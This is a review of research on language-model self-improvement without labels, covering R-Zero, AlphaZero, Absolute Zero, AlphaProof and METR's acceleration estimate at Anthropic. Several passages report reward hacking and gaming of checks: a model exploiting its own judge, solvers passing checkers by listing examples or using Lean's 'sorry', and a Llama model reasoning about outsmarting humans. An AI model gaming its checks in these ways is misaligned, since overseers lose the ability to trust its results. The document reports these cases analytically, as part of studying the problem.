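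The theory guarantees that a model will learn to give its most probable answer, but it has to assume that this answer is right. Huang, Block and colleagues tested that assumption on six tasks with seven models. Keeping the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat choosing the most probable word at each step. The most probable answer, y*(x), depends only on the base model, so sharpening has an end point. Once a model nearly always gives that answer, another round adds nothing, much as in Theorem 1 of He and colleagues, where all the probability moves to the first winner of the vote.

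### The generation-verification gap

A model can also judge answers directly, for example by reading a solution and deciding whether it is correct. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much this could help. Let J(f) be the average accuracy of model f, and let f_w be the same model after its own judgements have filtered or reweighted its answers. The generation-verification gap is

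gap(f) = J(f_w) − J(f).

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and when judging them it accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. It then accepts half of all its answers, and 64% of those are right. The gap between this and the original 40% is 24 points, and it would be zero if the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate. Improvement also requires that the model's answers to a question vary in quality, and that training on the accepted answers reproduces their accuracy.

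The same example shows why the gains run out. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, every answer that passes the first round will pass the second, so accuracy stays at 64%. If its verdicts were independent, a second round would raise accuracy to 83%. Real judges are in between, because they miss some mistakes every time.

In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap on GSM8K shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The pace was similar for Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, so the process did not last longer in larger models. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, perhaps because the judge rejected rare but correct answers. Part of the smaller models' first-round improvement came from learning the required answer format, which the gap doesn't measure.

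Larger models had more to gain at the start. With some ways of judging, the gain from a model's own judgements, adjusted for its room to improve, grew steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. The smallest models usually had no gain. In small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, a 72-billion-weight Qwen model solved 8.8%, and its judgements added 17.0 points. The 7-billion-weight version gained nothing, so a task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

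Using a separate model as the judge may not remove the shared mistakes. Zenil compared 26 versions of open language models on simple digit sequences and found that their departures from a reference set of rules were more alike within a model family (correlation 0.47) than between families (0.29). He calls this finding exploratory. A survey by Chen and colleagues found that systems improved more when they had a stronger source of verification, with formal checkers the strongest and a model's own assessment the weakest.

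### Finding what the rules already fix

The main reply to the information argument is that a system can gain ability without gaining information about the world. The rules of Go, for example, determine the best move in every position. In the information theory sense, someone who knows the rules therefore has no uncertainty about the best move. But nobody can calculate that move from the rules in a reasonable time, so most of what a strong player knows comes from computation.

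*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) develops this reply. Classical information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence of the rules at once. The paper proposes a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a set of data. Computation can increase epiplexity. For example, AlphaZero became superhuman at board games from their rules alone, and mathematicians derive new theorems from axioms they already have.

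Unlike ordinary entropy, epiplexity leaves out unpredictable noise. A long string from a good random-number program looks random to an observer who can't work out its starting value, so the observer can learn almost nothing from it. Simple rules for updating a grid of cells, however, can produce moving shapes that collide in regular ways, and an observer who can't simulate every cell can still learn how the shapes behave. But Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task.

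Zenil now largely agrees that computation can reveal more without creating information about the world. In another of his experiments, a program search considered more and more possible explanations of the same observations. In the largest search, averaging the predictions of every program that fitted gave 74.8% accuracy on later observations, compared with 54.4% for a neural network trained on the same data. The comparison favours the search because short programs had generated the sequences. But the extra accuracy came from computation and assumptions about the kind of rule involved, without further evidence. Giving more weight to shorter programs, as algorithmic theories of induction recommend, did worse than weighting all the programs equally.

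The data-processing inequality therefore sets no useful limit on improvement in mathematics, in games with known rules, or in predicting what a fully specified computer program will do. A closed loop may still fail at these tasks, because it must recognise a valid proof or a winning position when it finds one, and the experiments with majority votes and self-judging show that language models often fail to do this.

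### Facts that no computation can supply

A model gains little from judging its own answers about facts that don't follow from anything else it knows. Song and colleagues tested Qwen models on trivia questions. The largest answered 41% correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgement changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. A model that hasn't learned who held an office in a certain year usually can't recognise the right name among its guesses either.

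A model can also half learn a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. When they later trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to recognise them. Self-training might therefore recover some facts that a model has partly learned or begun to forget.

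This is weaker evidence for self-improvement than it may seem. Davidson and colleagues mainly tested the models on answers that someone else had proposed, half of them wrong. A system learning only from itself has to propose the right answer before it can recognise it. The models were also poor judges of facts that had changed. After training on a new answer, they gave it when asked but still accepted the old one as correct too.

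With too little training data, the models could neither produce a fact nor recognise it. The team found a similar pattern when they asked leading models from OpenAI and Google about share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did worst on the lottery numbers, which receive the least coverage. Past draws don't determine the next one, so a model that has never seen a winning number can't work it out by reasoning about the others.

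Many questions fall between Go and the lottery. For example, the boiling point of a new compound follows in principle from known physics, so a system with enough computing power could work it out without an experiment. If the calculation needs more computing power than is available, someone has to measure the boiling point.

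## Models that write and judge their own problems

Most of the label-free methods described so far need people to supply the questions. A loop meant to run for a long time would keep needing new questions, and they would have to get harder as the model improved. Proposer-solver training tries to provide them by having one copy of a model write problems for another copy to solve.

### One copy sets problems for the other

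Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, call the two copies the Challenger and the Solver. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one 10 times.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards the Challenger for questions that divide the Solver. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, minus a penalty for questions that closely resemble others in the batch.
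3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 new questions. A program keeps those on which 3 to 7 of the Solver's 10 answers match the most common one, and uses that answer as the label.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the Solver for reaching those labels.

Apart from the penalty, the Challenger's reward is zero when all 10 answers agree and highest when 5 do. As the Solver improves, it answers the old questions consistently, so the Challenger has to write harder ones to earn the same reward.

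The same rule makes the labels less reliable. If five answers agree and the other five are all different, the most common answer has a fair chance of being right. If the other five agree on a second answer, the vote is tied and the label is little better than a coin flip, but the Challenger gets the same reward. It can also get that reward with an ambiguous question that has no single right answer. Step 3 then discards every question on which more than 7 answers agree, although the labels with the most support were the most accurate in the 2022 PaLM experiment. R-Zero accepts more wrong labels in exchange for questions the Solver can still learn from.

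The team tracked the average score on mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 base models.

| Model size (weights) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round. By round 4 every model was below its best score, but still well above its starting score. Huang, Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models start declining later. The evidence is thin, since the 4-billion-weight model gained only one point between rounds 1 and 3. In Wang, Li and colleagues' run of R-Zero on a Qwen model of the same size, the decline also came several rounds later.

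Training the Challenger accounts for only part of the improvement. The 4-billion-weight model gained 2.4 points when an untrained Challenger wrote its questions and about 7 when a trained one did. An 8-billion-weight Qwen model gained 3.5 points with an untrained Challenger and 5.1 with a trained one, so most of its improvement didn't depend on the Challenger learning to write better questions. Two models derived from Meta's Llama gained less than 3 points even with a trained Challenger.

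Several other systems use something from outside the model. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the question-writer up to five example questions to keep it on track. *Dr. Zero* (2026) connects both copies to a search environment. *Agent0* adds tools, on the grounds that earlier loops were usually limited by what the model could already do. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model sets itself programming tasks, so a computer can check the answers by running code.

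### Judging solutions to logic puzzles

R-Zero's questions and labels change together, so it is hard to tell which limits the Solver. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) supplied the questions and tested how much a model can learn from judging its own solutions.

They used puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a liar, and Bob says that they are both truth-tellers. If Bob were telling the truth, Ann would be a truth-teller who had said something false, which is impossible. So Bob is a liar and Ann is a truth-teller. Each extra person doubles the number of combinations to consider, from 4 with two people to 256 with eight. A program can write such puzzles at any size and check the answers exactly.

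The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. In the standard setting, a solution counted as good if at least 60% of its verdicts were "correct", and as bad if at least 60% were "incorrect". Training made the good solutions more probable relative to the bad ones. In another version, the model also criticised and rewrote its solutions, and learned from cases where its verdict changed from incorrect to correct. For comparison, the team trained the same models with the correct answers in place of the model's verdicts. All the training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

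| Model | Before training | Own verdicts | Own criticism and rewriting | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Among Google's open Gemma models, the 4-billion-weight model improved by about 31% relative to its starting score, while the smallest barely changed. For the Gemma models, the column for own verdicts shows the result from the best of four thresholds. The other three lowered the smallest model's score.

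Qi and colleagues note that the 12-billion-weight model reached 98.5% of the score it got when trained with correct answers. But it already scored 47.5% before training, so a fairer measure is how much of the gain from training with correct answers it achieved without them. That share was 87% for the 12-billion-weight model, 72% for the 4-billion-weight model and 16% for Qwen. Only the 12-billion-weight model came close to matching training with correct answers. This may mean that larger models need less outside feedback, but the team didn't train anything larger.

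Even a poor judge can provide some signal. On a balanced sample of 100 solutions, the 4-billion-weight model accepted 26 of the 50 correct ones and rejected 29 of the 50 wrong ones. On the smallest test puzzles, where 62% of its solutions were right, judging at those rates would give a generation-verification gap of about 5 points. Over many examples, even a gap that small pushes training towards correct solutions. After one round, the model accepted 31 of the correct solutions and rejected 41 of the wrong ones, so its judgement had improved too.

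Repeating the process on the same puzzles brought smaller gains each time. The 4-billion-weight model went from 40.7% to 43.3% and then 44.1%, still below its score after a single round with correct answers. Its pass@32 rose only from 78.0% before training to 78.8% after three rounds, as one would expect from sharpening.

The team also tried training in stages, first on problems with two or three people and then on problems with four or five. The table gives the best result for each combination of feedback.

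| Feedback on 2–3 people | Feedback on 4–5 people | Score on all test puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdicts | Own verdicts | 44.8% |
| Correct answers | Own verdicts | 48.0% |
| Own verdicts | Correct answers | 53.3% |
| Correct answers | Correct answers | 53.3% |

The model scored 46.6% after training with correct answers on only the smaller puzzles. Further training on larger puzzles added at most 1.4 points when it relied on the model's own judgments, compared with 6.7 points when it used correct answers. Training first with correct answers on easy puzzles therefore did little to help this model teach itself harder ones.

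Gains were also modest on more varied questions. After training on its own verdicts about 20,000 reasoning problems, the 4-billion-weight model rose from 75.8% to 77.4% on MATH-500 and fell from 89.2% to 89.0% on GSM8K. Qi and colleagues suspect the model can't reliably spot a plausible but flawed argument, though they say they can't separate this from the effect of the change in questions. In a small check, the same model judged solutions to MATH problems more accurately than puzzle solutions, so poor judgement may not be the main cause of the modest gains.

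### From 10-digit sums to 70-digit sums

In a simpler setting, *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that taught itself to solve far harder problems than those it started with. The model was a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, with only 14 million weights and no earlier training. It first learned from two million additions with correct answers, using numbers of up to 10 digits. In each later round, a program wrote 50,000 additions one digit longer, the model answered them, and it then trained on those answers and the earlier data. After 60 rounds, it was more than 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits.

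The jump from 10 digits to 100 in the paper's abstract combines two experiments. The model that reached 100 digits started from 16, and it read and wrote every number backwards, with units first. This order makes addition much easier because each digit of the answer depends only on one pair of digits and the carry.

Even the 70-digit result goes well beyond sharpening. Lee and colleagues don't report pass@k, but a model that can manage only slightly longer sums than it has practised would have almost no chance of adding 70-digit numbers correctly, however often it tried. The trained model therefore probably passed its starting ability even in the strictest of the four senses. This doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because the rules of addition, like those of Go, determine every answer. The model had learned those rules for short numbers from its first two million examples.

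The small steps were essential because a model that is reliable at 10 digits is usually almost as reliable at 11, so most of its new training data is correct. The team trained ten models on backwards addition and found that those below 98% accuracy at 11 digits got worse when they trained on more of their own answers. Small losses also compound over many rounds. If each round kept 99% of the previous round's accuracy, 55% would remain after 60 rounds, but if each kept 99.9%, 94% would remain. The researchers call the resulting collapse an "error avalanche".

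Filtering kept the losses small, and without it, accuracy on ordinary addition collapsed after a few rounds. Wrong answers were usually too short, so a program removed answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. For multiplication, the team trained five models separately and kept an answer only when at least four of them agreed. On products of 5-digit and 6-digit numbers, this raised the accuracy of the training labels from 31% to 93.3%. With both filters, the models went from 5-digit to 9-digit multiplication in 31 rounds.

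This is nearly the opposite of R-Zero's filter, which removes questions with strong agreement among answers. R-Zero relies on disagreement to find hard questions because it has no other measure of difficulty. Lee and colleagues could measure difficulty by counting digits, so they could choose harder problems and still require near-unanimous answers.

The uniform rule for addition also mattered, because each extra digit requires only one more use of a procedure the model already knows. Multiplication worked only when the model wrote out the intermediate steps. Without them, it couldn't solve even slightly longer problems, so it had no correct answers to learn from.

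Progress could also speed up as training went on, because the models generalised further beyond the lengths they had practised. The researchers could then add several lengths at once, which cut the number of rounds needed for 10-digit multiplication from 41 to 19. But they used correct answers to decide how many lengths each round could safely add, which a label-free system couldn't do.

### Do the same conditions hold for open-ended reasoning?

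The logic puzzles share several advantages with addition: their rules never change, the number of people measures their difficulty, and a program can write as many as needed. The 4-billion-parameter model also started with training on correct answers to easy cases. But after that training, it solved only 78.4% of puzzles with two or three people and 52.6% of those with four or five. The addition models needed to be almost perfect at the next level before their own answers made good training data.

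This comparison doesn't rule out a similar climb on the puzzles. Qi and colleagues added two people at a time, which quadruples the number of combinations, and they didn't filter solutions by agreement among separately trained models. Smaller steps, stricter filtering or a stronger starting model might work better.

Open-ended reasoning meets fewer of these conditions. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled measure of difficulty for mathematics in general or for tasks in ordinary language. A slightly harder proof may also need an idea that none of the easier proofs used, in which case a model that is good at the easier ones may not get most of the harder ones right. The method seems most promising for long tasks made of familiar steps, such as calculations, where the main difficulty is avoiding mistakes.

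### Training from a list of topics

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, which makes wrong labels less harmful. People supply only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model writes a question on the topic, along with a worked solution and an answer. It then solves the question again from scratch and solves a reworded version. A program discards the question unless both attempts reach the original answer. It also discards questions for which the model in training already gives that answer every time.

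Training on the remaining questions works much as it does in CANON, Gkountouras and colleagues' method. One copy of the model, the student, sees only the question and learns from a teacher copy that also sees the worked solution and answer. Here the teacher isn't frozen; its weights are a running average of the student's. The answer is only a hint to the teacher, whose own knowledge can partly outweigh a wrong one. With the filters off and 75% of the answers made wrong, this training lowered the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by 1.9 points, while fine-tuning directly on the same answers lowered it by 5.7.

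With the filters on, Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, rose from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU when it answered immediately. Much of that gain may be elicitation of existing ability, because the untrained model already scored 69.9% when it could reason first. With reasoning, training raised its MMLU score only to 71.1%, though its GSM8K score rose from 72.7% to 80.9%. A larger version, also reasoning first, improved from 71.3% to 76.0% on average over four benchmarks, compared with 75.3% after the same kind of training with human-written questions and correct solutions.

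People still chose the training topics to match the benchmarks, using the benchmarks' own category names where they could. Results on other tests were mixed. The smaller model's MATH-500 score fell by 4.9 points when it trained on topics from three benchmarks together, but rose by 7.6 points when it trained on topics from only two of them, MMLU and GSM8K.

The gains also levelled off. When answering MMLU questions without reasoning first, the smaller model scored 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both 12 and 20. This is more stable than majority-vote training, which often collapsed, but the 13 rounds after the seventh brought no improvement. Sick and colleagues write that their method can only amplify knowledge the model already has, and that errors the model makes consistently still pass the filters. They leave to future work the problem of choosing when to stop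 without labels.

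## Self-improvement with a game, a program or a proof checker as judge

In Sick and colleagues' method, the model does its own filtering, so its consistent errors get through. An outside checker, such as the rules of chess, doesn't share those errors. A chess program that rates its position as a certain win still loses if its opponent checkmates it, and it can learn from that loss without anyone telling it which moves were good.

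### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and a neural network with random weights, but no human games. For any position, the network produces a probability p(a) for each move a and an estimate v of the final result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Training repeats four steps:

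1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. The search favours moves that the network considers likely or that have led to promising positions, but it also explores moves it has rarely tried.
2. The share of the search that went to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π(a), and the program chooses its move from these.
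3. When the game ends, the rules give the result z, which is 1, 0 or −1.
4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z, and the updated network guides the next games.

For each position, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a) + c·‖θ‖²,

where the last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a strong reply by the opponent to the first move, so it spends 25%, 70% and 5% of its effort on the three moves. Training then makes the second move more likely in similar positions. A majority vote over the network's own choices would have reinforced the first move instead.

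The search can improve on the network because it looks ahead, sometimes as far as positions where the game is over. A better network also improves the search, so the search can keep finding moves the network alone would miss. Self-play also provides an opponent that improves as fast as the program. By contrast, when Song and colleagues' language models judged their own answers, the benefit almost disappeared within two or three rounds.

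AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. After training, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been much better at choosing which positions to examine. In shogi, it played 100 games against Elmo, a champion program, winning 90, losing 8 and drawing 2. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero, an earlier self-taught program.

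AlphaZero passed its starting ability in all four senses. The untrained network's single moves were close to random, and neither taking a vote among them nor making more attempts would have helped. If beating Stockfish takes 40 good moves, and a random player has a one-in-ten chance of finding each, it will win about once in 10⁴⁰ games. The starting program had a tree search, but no real computer could have run it long enough to find the best moves. AlphaZero's gain came from computation rather than new information about the world.

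But a random network is easy to surpass, and a language model starts with far more ability. Board games are also unusually well suited to self-improvement because every game ends in a clear result.

### Programs that check self-written tasks

*Absolute Zero* applies the idea to language models. One model both writes and solves programming tasks, and a computer runs the code in Python to determine the correct answers. In each task, the model has to predict a program's output from its input, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

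Suppose the model writes a Python program that adds up the squares of the numbers in a list, and chooses 1, 2, 3 as the input. Running the program gives 14. If most of the model's predictions are 36, the square of the sum, a majority vote would reward 36, but checking predictions against the program's actual output rewards only 14.

The model also earns a reward for writing useful tasks, equal to 1 minus its success rate at solving the task, or zero if it always succeeds or always fails. R-Zero has no checker, so it uses disagreement among answers instead.

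The training data began with one program that only returns its input. After training, a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights had improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding benchmarks and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems. Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tasks like those in training, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 steps while the other two kept improving.

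As with R-Zero, much of the gain did not depend on learning to write better tasks. The general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 39.8% to 46.8% overall when it trained on both writing and solving tasks, and to 45.4% when it trained only on solving them.

These scores come from one greedy answer per question, so they show only that the models passed their starting pass@1. Some of the gain may come from eliciting ability the models already had. The general-purpose model's mathematics score rose from 27.5% to 38.4%, but Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 37.0%. Shao and colleagues found that even rewards for wrong answers can raise Qwen models' mathematics scores.

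### AlphaProof

Formal mathematics provides better evidence of new ability. Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its core program verifies every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that finds Lean proofs. A network with 3 billion weights suggests the next command, called a tactic, and estimates how much of the proof remains. A tree search based on AlphaZero's then tries the suggestions. The system loses one point for each tactic, which encourages short proofs. If a tactic splits the problem into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward the penalty, so the system also learns to divide problems evenly.

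Before AlphaProof began improving itself, its network trained on about 300 billion fragments of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human-written proofs. It also needed a supply of problems, because mathematics has no single starting position from which self-play can reach everything else. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn by proving or disproving them.

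The main training used computing equivalent to running 4,000 Google TPU chips for 20 days. AlphaProof can then train further on variants of a hard problem, such as simpler or more general versions. Hubert and colleagues also call this test-time reinforcement learning, but Lean checks which attempts succeed, whereas TTRL relies on a vote.

They tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and from the Putnam, an American university competition.

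| Average computing per problem, on one chip | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days of further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days of further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The best earlier system in the comparison solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems scored one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days on each solution, far longer than contestants have.

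Hubert and colleagues also report something close to a pass@k test. The fully trained system solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Versions from earlier in training could not match that rate even with vastly more search. So training did more than reduce the search needed to find solutions already within reach, and AlphaProof probably passed its starting ability in the third sense. The result is also some evidence that it did so in the fourth sense, although the earlier versions might have caught up with a still larger search.

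Newer systems that use a proof checker have done better on competition problems. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, and two other systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. Another, Aristotle, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also each written Lean versions of solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These results don't show how much of the systems' ability came from training on their own attempts. Aristotle, for example, also reasons in ordinary language.

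### The Countdown experiment

A model might not need a separate checker if checking is easy enough for it to do reliably. He et al., whose majority-vote runs collapsed, tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 7 and 25 can make 53 as 4 × 7 + 25. Finding a solution can take many attempts, but checking this one takes only one multiplication and one addition.

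He and colleagues trained Qwen base models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 4,000 puzzles. Each model wrote an expression and then, in response to a separate prompt, judged whether it was correct. Both models did better on new puzzles when trained with this self-verification reward than with a reward for low entropy. The self-verification reward became less accurate around step 200, which the team attributes to the model trying to exploit its own judge. Its accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising.

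The paper classes self-verification as an external reward because checking a solution is easier than finding one. But the model gives the verdict, so this is a closed loop unless something else supplied the reward. There is some doubt about this because the paper mentions using a "ground truth scoring function" for "reward score computation". If that function had supplied the training reward, self-verification would have been the same as training on correct answers, which the experiment treats as a separate condition. The reward's accuracy also would not have dipped at step 200. The paper later calls the self-verification reward the proxy used during training. Most likely, the model's verdicts trained it, and the scoring function only measured the results.

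If so, the experiment shows that a closed loop can keep improving throughout a run when the model can do the check itself. That is an important exception to the collapses He and colleagues saw elsewhere, but the experiment used only small models and one kind of puzzle. The reward's accuracy settled above 50%, which alone is weak evidence that the verdicts were useful, because a judge that accepts everything is accurate 60% of the time if 60% of solutions are right. The rise in correct solutions is better evidence.

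He and colleagues also argue that external rewards remain reliable however capable the model becomes. This is true of a program that evaluates arithmetic, but the Countdown result doesn't support it. The base model, with 1.7 billion weights, improved with only one of two verification prompts, whereas a real arithmetic checker wouldn't depend on a prompt's wording. An instruction-tuned version worked with both prompts and rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

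### Where outside checkers fall short

Many tasks have no reliable checker. Chen and colleagues find that self-training works on code and mathematics, where answers are checkable, and degrades elsewhere. In a study they describe, language models revising literary translations mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, with smaller and less consistent gains in faithfulness to the original. Experiments can provide a check in some fields, including AI research, but they take time and money. Even in mathematics, Lean doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, whereas research also requires new concepts and some sense of what is interesting.

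A model can also satisfy a checker without doing the intended task. In *Absolute Zero*, the solver could reproduce the examples it is given by writing a program that lists them, so it gets only half the examples and Python tests its program on the rest. The system also runs each program twice and compares the outputs to exclude random programs, but one that returns heads or tails at random would still pass half the time.

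Lean has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing proof, and AlphaProof's training environment has to reject tactics that use it. A statement mistranslated into Lean is harder to catch. For example, nobody knows whether there are infinitely many numbers p for which p *and* p + 2 are both prime. If a translation says "or" instead of "and", the statement follows easily from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, and Lean will accept the proof. Such an error does little harm in practice problems but would be serious in a claimed solution. For the 2024 IMO, experts wrote the Lean statements by hand.

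Even with a perfect checker, rare successes are a problem because a model has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a task fails. *Absolute Zero* also gives the model no reward for writing such a task, even though the task may be just beyond its ability. AlphaZero avoids this problem by playing an opponent of its own strength, and AlphaProof reduces it by training on millions of problems and easier variants. Yet even after its longest additional training, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 75.7% in number theory and 72.6% in algebra. Rare successes may explain only part of this gap.

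Skills learned on checkable tasks might carry over to other work, but these experiments provide little evidence of it. AlphaZero needed a separately trained network for each game. *Absolute Zero* reports transfer from code to mathematics. Its coding model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, compared with an average of 0.65 for six models that other teams had trained on human-selected coding problems. Four of those six began as instruction-tuned models, which had less left to gain. The other two began from the same coding model as *Absolute Zero* and gained about 4 points, so its model's advantage is smaller than the averages suggest. Mathematics benchmarks also have checkable answers, so the result doesn't show that training on code would help a model judge an essay or choose a research question.

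### Is this improvement without external supervision?

AlphaZero used no human labels. *Absolute Zero* started from models that had already learned from human labels, but it added no new ones. AlphaProof learned from human proofs before its main training and used problems written by people, but Lean checked its attempts. All three fit Yang and colleagues' definition of self-improvement, which permits outside checkers.

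The rules of chess, Python and Lean gave all three systems an outside signal of right and wrong throughout training, as an answer key would, so in that broad sense the systems were supervised. Unlike an answer key, which covers only questions that someone has already solved, a checker can also judge new solutions, including ones that no person could have found, so human ability doesn't limit what the system can learn. The claim that training without labels can't take a system past its starting ability is false when the training includes such a checker, though it may still hold for many closed loops.

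Chen and colleagues distinguish improvement against a fixed outside standard from open-ended self-improvement, in which a system also changes the standard or the way it improves. AlphaZero is an example of the first kind. Its gains compounded, since a better network produced better games to learn from, but people had designed its learning method, which stayed the same throughout.

A checker also tests only what its designers built it to test. During *Absolute Zero*'s training, a Llama model wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart" intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Python checked only the answers, so it could not catch this. The researchers conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

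## AI systems in the research that builds their successors

When AI systems help build their successors, they work on the learning method itself, which people fixed in advance for AlphaZero. They can propose new training data, another reward or a different network design, then write the code and test the result. The successor needn't be a retrained copy of the system that did the research, because developers can train it from scratch on other data. A limit on what a model can learn from its own answers therefore doesn't directly limit its successor.

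### Experiments as outside feedback

Suppose an AI system proposes two changes to the way a language model trains. To compare them, it trains one small model with each change and measures the error of both on text that neither has seen. The usual measure is the average over N fragments of

error = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | the text before xᵢ),

where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next. A model that gives every correct fragment a probability of 1/8 has an error of 3 bits. If change A lowers the error to 2.95 bits and change B raises it to 3.02, A did better, even if the AI system would have voted for B every time. The people who wrote the text determined the right answers, though nobody labelled anything for the experiment.

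This feedback violates the assumption behind the data-processing inequality, that each model depends on the world only through the model before it. Picking the best of 1,000 proposed changes adds at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. But if those bits identify a better training method, the next model may learn much more from the same text. Collecting new data adds information more directly.

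An experiment is a less reliable check than a proof checker. Suppose none of the 1,000 changes has any effect, but chance variation between training runs typically moves the error by 0.01 bits. The best of the 1,000 will still look better by about 0.03 bits. Repeating the best run and testing it on fresh text would expose the mistake, but would take more computing. A real improvement in a small model may also fail in a large one, as the gains of Anthropic's AI agents did. Lower error on unseen text also doesn't guarantee that a model will be more useful.

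### METR's investigation at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most detailed public evidence on whether AI is speeding up this kind of research. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in research and development (R&D), and whether anything was likely to stop it.

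METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it used mostly for data analysis.

The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on the computing power used in training and how efficiently Anthropic trains its models. It also saw internal staff surveys and data on headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It interviewed about 15 employees, but not about especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted.

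### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, which lets researchers compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025.

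| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings nearly two years of earlier progress. The 95% interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one analysis. The choice of analysis matters more at the low end, where an estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

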